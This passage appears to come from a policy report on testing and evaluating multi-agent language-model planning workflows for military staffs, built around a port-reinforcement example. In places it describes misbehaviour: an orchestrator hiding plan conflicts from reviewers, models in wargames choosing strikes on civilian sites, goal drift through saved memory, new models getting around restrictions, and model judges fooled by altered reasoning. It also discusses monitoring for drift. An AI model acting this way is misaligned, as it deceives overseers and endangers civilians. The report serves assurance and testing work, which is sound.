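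The remaining assumptions are that test results stay valid until somebody declares a change, that an operator can supervise the system, and that its objective stays fixed. Objectives are hard to test because an agent that changes its priorities in response to new intelligence can look the same from outside as one that has misread the commander's intent.

The study acknowledges its limits. It includes no experiments and mostly infers the problems from how agents work and what the test methods require. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and public documents tend to leave out the practical knowledge of people who run test ranges. The study draws mainly on American, British and NATO documents, along with interviews with about a dozen experts found through personal contacts. The eight assumptions are therefore best used as a checklist for examining an assurance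 case, not as a measure of how often tests mislead.

A human staff would fail most of the same checks. Officers choose their own sources, change their minds and write different plans from the same order, yet armed forces still assess headquarters through exercises. This is a good objection to calling agents untestable. But examiners have long experience of how tired or badly trained officers fail. One officer's odd mistake is also unlikely to occur in every headquarters on the same day, whereas systems built on the same model can all fail together, according to the study.

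Published guidance already covers much of this. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices from nearly two years of unofficial talks among American, Chinese, Indian and European experts. It recommends that testers work under conditions close to real operations and assess the whole system as well as its components. It also recommends that they give special attention to language models, including how they retrieve documents, and that any test plan relying on simulation specify how testers will validate it.

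The 22 practices in the summary have no thresholds, so a programme could follow them all and still accept a workflow that fails one time in five. Still, the extent of agreement between experts from rival countries is encouraging.

### How far the numbers go

Suppose the port task takes twelve steps and each has a 98 per cent chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all twelve are right is 0.98¹², or about 78 per cent. More than one run in five would contain an error, even though each step was right 98 per cent of the time when tested alone. For 95 per cent of runs to be free of errors, each step would have to be right about 99.6 per cent of the time.

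Real steps aren't independent, because each uses what earlier steps produced. If the summary puts the missile battery in the wrong place, the strike plan and the collection plan will both be wrong, however well the agents that write them do their work. Dependence can make the share of runs without errors higher or lower than 78 per cent. When each of the twelve steps is right in 98 per cent of complete runs, that share is highest, at 98 per cent, if all the errors fall in the same 2 per cent of runs. It is lowest, at 76 per cent, if no two errors fall in the same run, because the twelve steps then cause errors in 24 per cent of runs.

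Later steps may also repair earlier errors. If each step introduces an error into 2 per cent of error-free runs and fixes an existing error 30 per cent of the time, about 94 per cent of runs end without an error. The team has to measure complete runs to get these figures, because component tests don't show how an agent performs after another agent's mistake.

It also has to decide how many runs are enough. The reasoning behind the 300 halts in the "governable" example applies equally to plans. After n independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is

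p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A headquarters that runs the workflow 400 times a day could therefore still see four failures a day after 300 perfect runs.

The formula also holds only if the runs are independent samples of the work the agents will do. If the 300 runs are thirty repeats of ten scenarios, the testers have learned a lot about those ten but little about any others. If each scenario counts as a single trial, agents that succeed in all ten could still fail in up to about a quarter of all scenarios. Testing more scenarios would help much more than adding repeats.

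A supplier can make an unreliable agent look excellent by reporting whether it succeeds at least once in several tries. If each try has an independent 70 per cent chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 99.8 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3⁵), but all five will succeed only 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). One success is enough when a planner reads all five drafts and can recognise the good one, but a night shift that will use whatever the agent produces at 02:00 needs it to succeed every time.

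### Tests of planning

The closest public test to the port staff's work covers mission analysis, where a staff establishes its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone drafts a course of action. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty current models on ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents with gaps and contradictions. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items, which another language model used to grade the models' briefs. To pass one item, a brief must mention the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for a possible order to change the regime.

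The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main test, models passed 58 per cent of the items whose answer was stated in a single document, 49 per cent of those that required combining several facts, and 33 per cent of those that required inference. About six in ten failures were omissions, which an officer can't find by checking a summary's references. The briefs also contained about four of the listed mistakes each, such as presenting a moderately confident attribution as confirmed fact.

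Grading such work is hard for people too. When four qualified planners marked a sample of verdicts, their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the model's grades barely changed this, so the model seems a reasonable substitute for another planner when comparing systems. However, a headquarters shouldn't base acceptance on the opinion of a single planner or model.

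Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not include briefs by human staffs, so it is unknown whether a real headquarters would score above or below 62 per cent. They gave each model its documents in a single prompt, so the scores don't show how agents would perform. Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI, the main contractor for Thunderforge, but the team released the documents, items and graded briefs for others to check.

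Their results show why the choice of scenarios matters. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's fifty briefs, all in two of the ten crises. Testers who used only the other eight crises would have seen forty complete briefs and calculated a failure rate of at most 7 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in the full test.

Some tests of whether AI speeds up decisions have included comparisons with people. In the US Air Force's DASH experiments, developers build AI tools for the crews who direct air battles. The second experiment, in 2025, was about choosing a weapon system to use against a target. Air University describes final demonstrations that compared people working alone with people using the tools. According to the Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software returned answers in under ten seconds and was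 about as accurate as people.

But Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the plans wouldn't have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* adds that some called for using infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather.

The number of plans is itself a problem, because somebody has to find the invalid ones. Two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The Air Force reported that in one case 70 per cent of recommendations were valid. At that rate, about 90 of every 300 would be invalid.

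In the third experiment, in September 2025, people and AI tools produced complete courses of action. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training doesn't usually cover this kind of scenario, which may partly explain people's lower score.

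The result is still a good reason not to assume that human plans are sound. But 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, and picking the best one afterwards inflates the score, just as counting the best of five tries does. The Air Force also produced these figures about its own programme. Before using them in an assurance case, a tester would need to know how many plans the judges saw, whether they knew which ones came from a machine, and what kind of software was tested, since an AI tool for battle management needn't contain a language model.

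In a better study, experienced officers would grade courses of action written by a language model and by humans, without knowing which were which. No such study seems to be public, so for now a headquarters that wants this evidence will have to run its own. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, write that public evaluations of complete systems "remain limited", and their paper proposes a design.

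### Models as leaders in a crisis

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) also tested what models choose when they play countries at war. The study ran 90 simulations of an air conflict with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, and each country could take three actions per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included five strikes on civilian sites, such as a hospital and a refugee camp, and five on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as a power station.

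LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one civilian site in two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. The gap between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 could be due to chance. Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate the civilian casualties from each type of strike on a civilian or mixed-use site. The average estimate rose from 16.5 per strike in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

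Half of the available actions were strikes, which may well have encouraged violence. But if every country had used all its actions and picked them at random, each simulation would have contained about 42 strikes on civilian sites, whereas LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.5. So the models avoided civilian targets, but not nearly reliably enough to meet a rule that forbids attacking them at all.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at once. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the violence. Models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying.

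Deadlines reversed the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a time limit. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a limit. These win rates are very rough, because each comes from only four to eight games. The pattern still matters when the staff must reinforce a port within 96 hours. If testers left out the deadline to save time, the agent might behave differently in the test than it would for the staff.

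Two other comparisons concern the advice a model gives. Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, describes a benchmark by his employer, Scale AI, and the think tank CSIS. Models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India.

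On a planning staff, an agent drafts an option, officers and lawyers review it, and the commander can refuse it. In the games, the models acted as heads of state and nobody could overrule them. The two sets of simulations also didn't measure whether officers accept bad suggestions, and the models in them are no longer the newest. The results therefore don't predict how often a staff with agents would attack a hospital.

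They do show that a model may choose an unlawful strike without being asked to, and that switching models can change how often this happens. The port testers should therefore put a hospital near the missile battery in some scenarios, and run the task again whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Claims that tests can support

Richard and colleagues think the public record can't support a broad claim such as "the planning system is reliable", but could support narrower claims if testing methods mature. Some of these concern rules that software enforces during a run, like those in the port gateway. Others depend on how testers define the task and grade the results.

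A mission envelope is a declared set of conditions within which the staff may rely on the agents. Makers of self-driving cars similarly declare the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a car. The port envelope might cover forces of up to 5,000 troops, deadlines of 48 to 120 hours, three named databases and at least one usable quay. Testers can then spread their scenarios across that range, including its edges, and report how much of it they covered. If someone asks for a plan to move 20,000 troops, the software should refuse, or warn that the tests don't apply.

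War is harder to describe in advance than road traffic, and an enemy has good reason to create conditions nobody listed. A very narrow envelope may also exclude the crises in which the staff most wants help. But it gives the fielding authority a definite claim to accept or reject.

Testers can also grade the whole trajectory instead of only the final plan. Suppose the supply agent reads last month's fuel table by mistake, and the total happens to match this month's. The load plan is correct, but the same mistake will produce a wrong plan as soon as the totals differ. By checking the trajectory, testers can find wrong tools, steps in the wrong order and actions the agent can't undo, even when the plan looks fine.

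Reading 300 trajectories takes people a long time, so developers often have another model grade them. Richard and colleagues urge caution about this practice. In the first benchmark to test such judges against expert grades, no judge did well on every type of task. In another experiment, researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, and the judge's false positives rose by up to 90 per cent. Model judges are useful for deciding which trajectories people should read first, but a headquarters shouldn't certify a system on the judges' grades alone.

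The last of these claims is about variation between runs. To measure this, testers fix the model, instructions, tools and starting memory, run the same task perhaps thirty times, and report the full spread of results. They might find that the recommended course of action finishes between hours 78 and 90, and that the agents recommend the same option in 24 runs out of 30. A commander should know that one run in five recommended something else, though those other plans may also be good.

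Without this measurement, nobody can tell whether a change has improved the workflow. Suppose 24 of 30 plans are sound with the old model and 27 of 30 with the new one. The improvement is ten percentage points, with a standard error of about nine, so it could easily be due to chance. According to a 2026 analysis that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

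### Three sound plans that don't fit together

The port workflow has a failure that component tests can't find. Suppose that in one run the agents return these plans, with times counted from the commander's order:

| Agent | Plan | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply | Transport aircraft begin landing at hour 36 | The strike has already disabled the missile battery |
| Strike | Aircraft attack the battery at hour 42 | A drone has already confirmed the battery's position |
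| Collection | A drone photographs the battery at hour 44 | The staff needs the picture before ships arrive at hour 60 |

A specialist could reasonably approve any one of these plans. Together, they send transport aircraft past a working battery six hours before the attack, and launch the attack two hours before anyone confirms the battery's location. Richard and colleagues use a similar example and point out that the orchestrator now does the coordination that staff officers used to do among themselves. A supply officer who talked to the strike planner might have noticed the problem.

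To test for it, the team first has every agent attach a schedule to its plan. The schedule lists each event, its start and finish in hours after the order, and the events that must come before it. If event B depends on event A, ordinary software checks that

finish of A + safety margin ≤ start of B.

The software belongs to the testers, and the orchestrator can't see its results. The team then collects runs in which experienced planners agree that the three plans fit together, and copies them. In some copies, a tester plants a conflict by changing one plan after an agent has finished it and before the orchestrator receives it. The change might move the airlift six hours earlier, or give a time in local hours without a label. Engineers call this fault injection. The team leaves the other copies unchanged to see whether the orchestrator reports conflicts that aren't there.

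The orchestrator passes a trial if it repairs the conflict correctly or reports it to a person. It fails if it overlooks or hides the conflict. It might hide the conflict by dropping the condition that the strike must come before the landings. The merged plan would then look consistent, and a tester who read only that plan would pass the orchestrator. The trajectory would show that the supply agent's draft included the condition and that the orchestrator dropped it when merging the drafts.

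If the orchestrator handles all 59 planted conflicts, the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of conflicts of these kinds. The conflicts should come from many different ports and forces, since 59 versions of one timetable would mostly show how the orchestrator handles that timetable. The team also needs to set a limit on false alarms, perhaps one in every twenty unchanged copies, as in the test of human reviewers.

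The team should also run the workflow without planting anything, to find out how often the agents produce such conflicts by themselves. If they do so in 3 of 30 independent runs, the true rate could be from about 2 to 27 per cent. That range is too wide for an acceptance criterion, but the result is enough to show that the conflicts occur without being planted.

The checking software can compare only what the agents write down. If the supply agent assumes that the main quay is intact but doesn't say so, the times in its schedule may all still be correct. The testers should therefore plant some conflicts in the source material, such as a report of a broken crane that only the collection agent reads. Experienced planners should also read a sample of the merged plans in full, looking for conflicts that no rule covers.

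## How long test results stay valid

A test report describes the workflow as it was on the day of the test. Its results stay current as long as the system in use is similar enough to the tested one for them to support the same claim. This depends more on how much the system has changed than on how old the test is. A two-year-old test of a transport calculator can still be current if the program hasn't changed, while last month's test of an agent may already be out of date.

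A headquarters has to judge separately, for each claim, whether the test results still support it. If the supplier replaces the language model, the planners' grades for 300 load plans become weak evidence of how good the system's future plans will be. But the gateway will probably still block agents from changing ownership records, because the model plays no part in enforcing that rule.

One of the eight assumptions that Richard and colleagues listed is that test results stay valid until somebody declares a change. This is reasonable for software that only engineers change, but an agent can also change while it is working.

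### Four kinds of change

Version control software saves every edit to a set of files, records who made it and when, and gives each version of the files a number. Testers attach their results to that number. The table shows how much of an agent the number covers.

| Change | Port example | What version control records | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | The supplier replaces the orchestrator's model | The new version, if the headquarters selects it | An update the supplier makes under the same name |
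| New tools or data | Engineers connect a tide database | The connection and the instructions for using it | The contents, which change every hour |
| Memory | The orchestrator has saved 900 notes from earlier plans | The code that saves and retrieves notes | The notes |
| Shift in goal | The orchestrator starts to favour speed over safety | The goal as written | How the agent interprets it |

The first gap is mostly a matter of contracts. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, directs agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppliers would then have to declare many updates that they could otherwise make silently. But a supplier might not regard a small adjustment to a content filter as material, even if it makes the orchestrator refuse to discuss a missile battery.

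Test results are harder to keep valid when an agent has memory. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent maintains the picture of a sea area from one watch to the next. It passes on its earlier inferences together with the observations, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. Nobody has changed the software, so no rule requires a new test. The headquarters could freeze the memory in its tested state, but then the agent couldn't carry the picture forward, which is its purpose.

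Memory can also shift an agent's goal. Suppose the commander chooses the fastest option in four exercises, and the orchestrator saves a note that the commander prefers speed. In a real crisis, it may then rank fast plans higher even though the commander has asked for low risk. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents gradually moved away from their assigned goals under pressure, in long contexts or after long deliberation, but found no accepted criterion for telling such drift from sensible adaptation. The headquarters can at least run the same task, with identical instructions from the commander, with and without the saved notes. If the ranking consistently differs, the notes are the cause.

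### The 30-day rule

The Department of War (2026) strategy memo of 9 January sets out Hegseth's 30-day target under the heading "AI Model Parity". It calls for a delivery schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed" within that time, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models.

GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes this as a mandate that the latest models must reach troops within 30 days. The actual wording requires only that the department be able to deploy a model that quickly, and doesn't clearly forbid a headquarters from keeping its old model for another month. The commentary in War on the Rocks also attributes a one-month mandate to NSPM-11, but the public text of NSPM-11 calls only for the most advanced models "without delay".

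Practice has been slower so far. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil. In June 2026 ChatGPT was due in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). Both arrived on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Their suppliers were new to the platform, though, and updating a model from an existing supplier should take less time.

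Hegseth argues for speed because models are improving so fast that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". Keeping an old model does have drawbacks, even if a test report makes it look like the cautious choice. Suppose a headquarters produces 20 plans a day, and 10 per cent have a serious error with the old model but only 6 per cent would with the new one. Delaying the switch by 60 days would then result in 48 more flawed plans. An enemy may also be using the newer model, or one like it.

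But nobody knows the 6 per cent figure before testing. If the true figure for this headquarters' work is 25 per cent, an immediate switch produces three more flawed plans every day until someone notices. The errors may also be of a new kind, and reviewers who have learned where the old model goes wrong will miss them because they will look in the same places.

The War on the Rocks commentary also argues that rushed deployment can slow adoption. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, its users learn not to trust it and stop using it.

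Much of the commentary's argument concerns staffing rather than time, since three testers can check far less in a month than fifty can. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The unit that was building clearer test processes for AI also lost people.

Security authorisation is a separate delay. The commentary says it can take 12 to 18 months, while Courtney gives three to six months or longer. Courtney says the Barrier Removal Board removes obstacles case by case, after they arise, and doesn't create a standing way for one service to accept a model that another has cleared. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department is piloting AI agents that do some of the authorisation paperwork. This could save weeks, but authorisation establishes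 only that a system is secure enough for a network, not that the load plans are right.

### What fits into a month

Suppose the headquarters already has 300 port tasks from its first round of tests. It can spare six planners, who grade for six hours a day and need 45 minutes per plan. Thirty days contain about 21 working days.

| Test of the new model | Work | Finished in 30 days? |
| --- | --- | --- |
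| Halt test and permission checks | A day or two by script | Yes |
| 300 plans, two graders each | 450 hours, or 12.5 working days | Yes |
| Reviewers look for planted errors in the new model's plans | About a week | Probably |
| 3,000 plans, one grader each, to look for failures as rare as one in a thousand | 2,250 hours, or 62.5 working days | No |
| Behaviour after 60 days of accumulated memory | 60 days, unless testers can simulate it | No |

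A month is therefore enough to find common failures in a workflow that already has a good test set, if the headquarters actually releases six planners. It is too short to find rare or slow failures, and probably too short to write the test set.

Civilian proposals allow a similar period for much narrower reviews. A June executive order provides for developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It also orders a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A House bill introduced in November would make reviews compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill allows 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to examine models for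 cyber threats and for their potential to help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Neither review would cover whether a model can plan an airlift, but early access could let military testers start sooner if the government let them use it.

The number of agents that need retesting is a bigger problem than how often they need it. GenAI.mil had more than 100,000 custom agents by July 2026, according to Edwards. If a new model replaced the one behind all of them and each agent needed only an hour of human testing, the work would take about 600 people a full month. The department will have to use scripts to check the agents that draft emails and save its testers for those whose errors could affect aircraft movements or the choice of targets.

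The new model could also start in a limited role. For the first month, the port staff might have both models draft load plans for planners to compare, but send only the old model's plans to the commander. This is compatible with Hegseth's wording. It wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants the new model in full use on day 30, but it would give the testers another month of realistic evidence.

A headquarters sometimes has to change models at short notice. Early in 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over contractual limits on the use of its models, the Pentagon ordered personnel to remove the company's products from all national security systems. In August, Vincent reports, a federal judge ruled against the government's actions. Any staff that had tested a workflow with Claude would have had to replace the model and collect much of the evidence again. So even a headquarters that never wants the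 newest model needs to be able to re-test quickly.

### Keeping evidence current

The simplest mechanism is an automatic re-test. When version control records a new model, tool or set of instructions, a script runs a fixed set of tasks and blocks the change if the results fall outside the normal variation between runs. A rule can also specify which tests each type of change requires, so that a new tide database doesn't lead to another 300 halts. But the script runs only when somebody declares a change, so 900 new notes in the orchestrator's memory would not trigger it. A fixed set of tasks also becomes less useful as developers tune the agents to pass it.

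A team can detect undeclared changes to a workflow by keeping a frozen reference copy with the same model, instructions and starting memory as the tested version. The team regularly gives the copy a sample of the real tasks and compares its plans with those of the workflow in use.

The comparison has to allow for chance. Suppose the copy recommends one option in 80 per cent of runs and another in 20 per cent. Two runs of the copy will then disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time, although nothing has changed. If the workflow in use disagrees with the copy on 50 of 100 tasks, and two runs of the copy disagree on 32 of 100, the difference is 18 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, which is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 tasks, the standard error would be about 15 points, too large for the team to draw a conclusion.

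A difference between the copy and the workflow in use doesn't show which is better, since the workflow in use may have learned something true about the port. The supplier may also withdraw the old model that the copy depends on. Testers often replay a task by giving the copy the recorded results of the live run's searches, but if the live agent relied on its memory instead of searching, there are no results to give. The copy therefore needs a snapshot of the databases and documents as they were during the live run.

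Monitoring means watching the workflow in use and raising an alarm when its behaviour moves away from a baseline. MI9, a framework that Richard and colleagues describe, does this partly with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a baseline P and recent behaviour Q, with M as their average, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the orchestrator searched for a current fuel report in 95 per cent of test runs but in only 40 per cent of last month's, the result is about 0.28. Somebody then has to decide whether 0.28 is a problem. Richard and colleagues call this calibration a primary unresolved issue, because no one has established how much change should lead to a re-test or a shutdown.

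Some monitors keep updating their baseline so that normal changes don't set off alarms, but they can then miss a gradual decline. If the share of runs with a fuel search falls by two percentage points a week, a monitor that compares each week with the previous four may never set off an alarm. The team should also compare current results with the original test, which stays fixed. Someone also has to set up the monitoring, and three of the ten project officials in the GAO's October audit didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use, KJZZ reported.

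An expiry date on the approval works even if nobody detects a change in the workflow. The chief of staff could approve the workflow for, say, 60 days or 5,000 runs, whichever comes first, after which it stops unless someone renews the approval on new evidence. The rule should count runs as well as days because the workflow's memory grows with use. To choose the limits, the team could test the workflow with two, four and eight weeks of accumulated notes and set the expiry before the point where results fall below the criterion. The approval could still run for weeks after a change on day 3, or expire during a crisis, when a commander will be tempted to renew it without new tests. The rule could allow one short extension in that case, with restrictions and a signature.

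Medical device regulators have a method that suits the 30-day rule better. Under a predetermined change control plan, on which the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2024, the maker gets approval in advance for a limited range of modifications. The fielding authority could likewise make the difficult choices before an update is urgent. For example, the port headquarters could agree that the supply agent may move to a newer version from the same supplier if that version passes the 300 tasks and gets no new tools. The agent would have to go back to the old version after any serious error.

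The method works best for small, predictable changes. A new frontier model may be able to do things the old one couldn't, including finding ways around a restriction, so passing the old tasks may not be enough. A change plan also covers only deliberate changes, so it doesn't cover an agent's memory going out of date.

### The withdrawn fuel estimate

Suppose the port staff has used the workflow for two months, keeping the orchestrator's memory between tasks. On day 1 of this example, a fuel office estimates that the port has 4,000 tonnes of aviation fuel. The orchestrator saves the figure, along with its own conclusion that transport aircraft can refuel there. On day 3, the office withdraws the estimate because inspectors have found water in two tanks. The withdrawal notice goes into the document store.

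On day 17 the staff asks for a plan. The orchestrator takes the port's fuel figure from its memory, without searching for a newer one, and puts it in its summary. The supply agent checks the headquarters' fuel but relies on the summary for the port's. It plans for aircraft to carry just enough fuel to reach their destination.

The version number is the same as on the day of the test, so there is no automatic re-test. The workflow's 60-day approval is still valid. Monitoring might have picked up the falling number of fuel searches, and a frozen copy with a snapshot of the document store might have found the withdrawal notice, if this task happened to be in the sample. None of these would reliably stop the plan. The headquarters needs an expiry rule for individual facts as well as for the workflow. With illustrative numbers, it might read:

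1. Every saved item carries the time at which its original source issued it and a lifetime for its type, such as 24 hours for fuel stocks, 6 hours for the position of a mobile missile battery and 30 days for the depth of a harbour. Copying or summarising an item does not restart the clock.
2. A conclusion expires as soon as any item it rests on expires.
3. The program around the model leaves expired items out of the prompt. If the agent can't find a current figure, the plan lists the quantity as unknown and shows the old figure, marked "expired", only to the responsible officer.
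4. When a source withdraws an item, the software blocks the item and everything derived from it within ten minutes, and alerts the officer responsible for each affected plan.
5. Only the fuel officer may extend the lifetime of a fuel figure, once, by up to 24 hours, with a reason in the log.
6. If a plan that reaches the commander relies on a blocked item, the chief of staff suspends the workflow until testers have found the cause.

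Under the second clause, a conclusion that rests on items with expiry times e₁ to eₙ expires at the earliest of those times, min(e₁, …, eₙ). A load plan that uses a fuel figure valid until noon and a crane report valid until Friday is therefore valid until noon. Without the last sentence of the first clause, an orchestrator that rewrote its notes every night would give the old estimate a new date each time.

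In the example, the estimate drops out of the prompt on day 2, before the office withdraws it. If someone had carelessly given fuel stocks a 30-day lifetime, the fourth clause would have blocked the figure on day 3. If a withdrawal notice gets lost, the figure still drops out when its lifetime ends.

The team can test the rule by running 300 copies of port tasks and withdrawing one item in each, sometimes before the orchestrator writes its summary and sometimes after the supply agent has received it. The rule passes if every block takes effect within ten minutes and no final plan relies on a withdrawn item.

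The difficult part is finding everything derived from the estimate. Richard and colleagues report that current systems often struggle to apply a correction everywhere once information has spread between agents and sessions, and that old and new versions can coexist without the system identifying which is valid. If the orchestrator saved the sentence "refuelling at the port is feasible" without a link to the estimate, the software can't identify that sentence as one to block. The headquarters could refuse to save any conclusion without such a link, but it would lose some useful notes. Restoring the memory from a backup made before day 1 would remove the estimate and every copy of it, along with everything else the orchestrator had saved since the backup.

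Short lifetimes also cause problems. If the enemy cuts the connection to the fuel office for two days, every fuel figure expires and the supply agent can't finish a load plan. The fuel officer then has to decide whether yesterday's figure is good enough, which is a reasonable responsibility for that role. The software also can't reach the pilot who wrote "4,000 tonnes at port" in a notebook on day 2, so someone has to telephone them.

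## Tracing an intelligence judgment back to its sources

Software can block every conclusion that rests on a withdrawn fuel estimate only if it has a record of what each conclusion rests on. A commander needs the same record to check where a claim came from. If a summary states that the missile battery has left the headland, somebody should be able to find out within minutes who reported it, when, and how sure they were. The Pentagon's principle that AI should be "traceable" doesn't specify what an officer should be able to trace, or how far back.

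Human analysts have worked under more exact rules for years. US intelligence agencies adopted common standards after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, as The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* recounts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issues these standards as directives. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers how analysts reason and write, and Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers how they cite sources.

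These directives apply to the intelligence agencies and the armed services' intelligence branches, so they may not formally cover a summary that the port staff makes for itself. They are still the obvious source of requirements, because they describe what a reader needs in order to trust an assessment.

### Holding a model to the analysts' standards

Under Directive 206, an analyst adds a numbered endnote whenever a specific judgment depends on a source. The note should cite "the most original source" that presents the information in a usable form, and let a reader find it. Analysts also describe what affects a source's quality, such as its age, its access to the facts and the possibility of deception.

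In the port summary, the sentence about the battery must therefore be traceable to the original report, not to a digest or the orchestrator's notes. The description of the source must also come from that report. A language model can easily write "a reliable source", but the directive requires analysts to take such descriptions from the source documents and to explain any substantial change. In a multi-agent assessment, the strike agent has read only the summary, so the software must pass the original references along with the text.

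Directive 203 gives exact meanings to the words analysts use for likelihood:

| Terms | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

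Likelihood is different from confidence, which reflects how good the basis for a judgment is. An analyst may think it likely that the battery has moved but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests entirely on one second-hand account. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

A model will use these terms if its instructions include the table, but it may choose "likely" only because the word fits the sentence. Testers can check by collecting claims that the workflow marked "likely" and finding out later what share were true. If that share is well outside 55 to 80 per cent, the workflow is badly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often it is right. When three agents each assess one condition that a plan depends on, each can correctly report that its condition will probably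 hold, although the whole plan has only a roughly even chance. If the conditions are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent.

Analysts must also separate information from assumptions and judgments. "A drone photographed an empty launch site at 05:10" is information. "The crew is not hiding the launchers nearby" is an assumption, and "the battery has moved" is a judgment that depends on it. When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. Models tend to write all three in the same tone, so a reader can mistake an assumption for information. The risk grows when agents work in sequence, because one agent's assumption becomes part of the next agent's input. Each statement therefore needs to be labeled as information, assumption or judgment, and to keep that label when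 it is passed on.

The directive's standard on alternatives would require the summary to consider other explanations for the empty site, such as the launchers being under camouflage a kilometre away. A model can produce ten such explanations in seconds, so the summary should assess the evidence for the plausible ones. It should also list observations that would distinguish between them, so that the collection agent could plan drone flights to look for them. Asking a separate agent to argue for each explanation may help, but agents that use the same model and read the same forty reports are likely to overlook the same things.

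Analysts must explain how a major judgment differs from earlier published analysis and what new information or reasoning led to the change. This standard gets less attention than others, but it may be the most awkward for language models. Suppose yesterday's summary placed the battery on the headland and today's doesn't, although no new report has arrived. The cause may be that the model generated different words this time. In that case, the change has no good explanation, and the headquarters should find this out before the commander acts on the new summary. The software can help by including yesterday's judgments in the prompt and asking for a reason for each change.

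The agencies review samples of their products against these standards, so the standards are more than advice. But *Sustaining Decision Advantage* warns that tradecraft can become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". It also argues that the standards date from a time of scarce, secret information and long written reports. This is a fair criticism of the format, since numbered endnotes suit a ten-page assessment better than a map of the coast that changes every minute. But a commander still needs to know whether a symbol on that map is based on a photograph or a guess.

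### The agencies' rules for AI

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that their staff can follow Directives 203 and 206. Agencies must also keep data traceable from inputs to outputs "to the maximum extent practicable" and periodically audit their AI. Staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI. The Biden administration's intelligence director signed the directive on 17 January 2025, and ODNI later made technical amendments to reflect President Trump's first orders.

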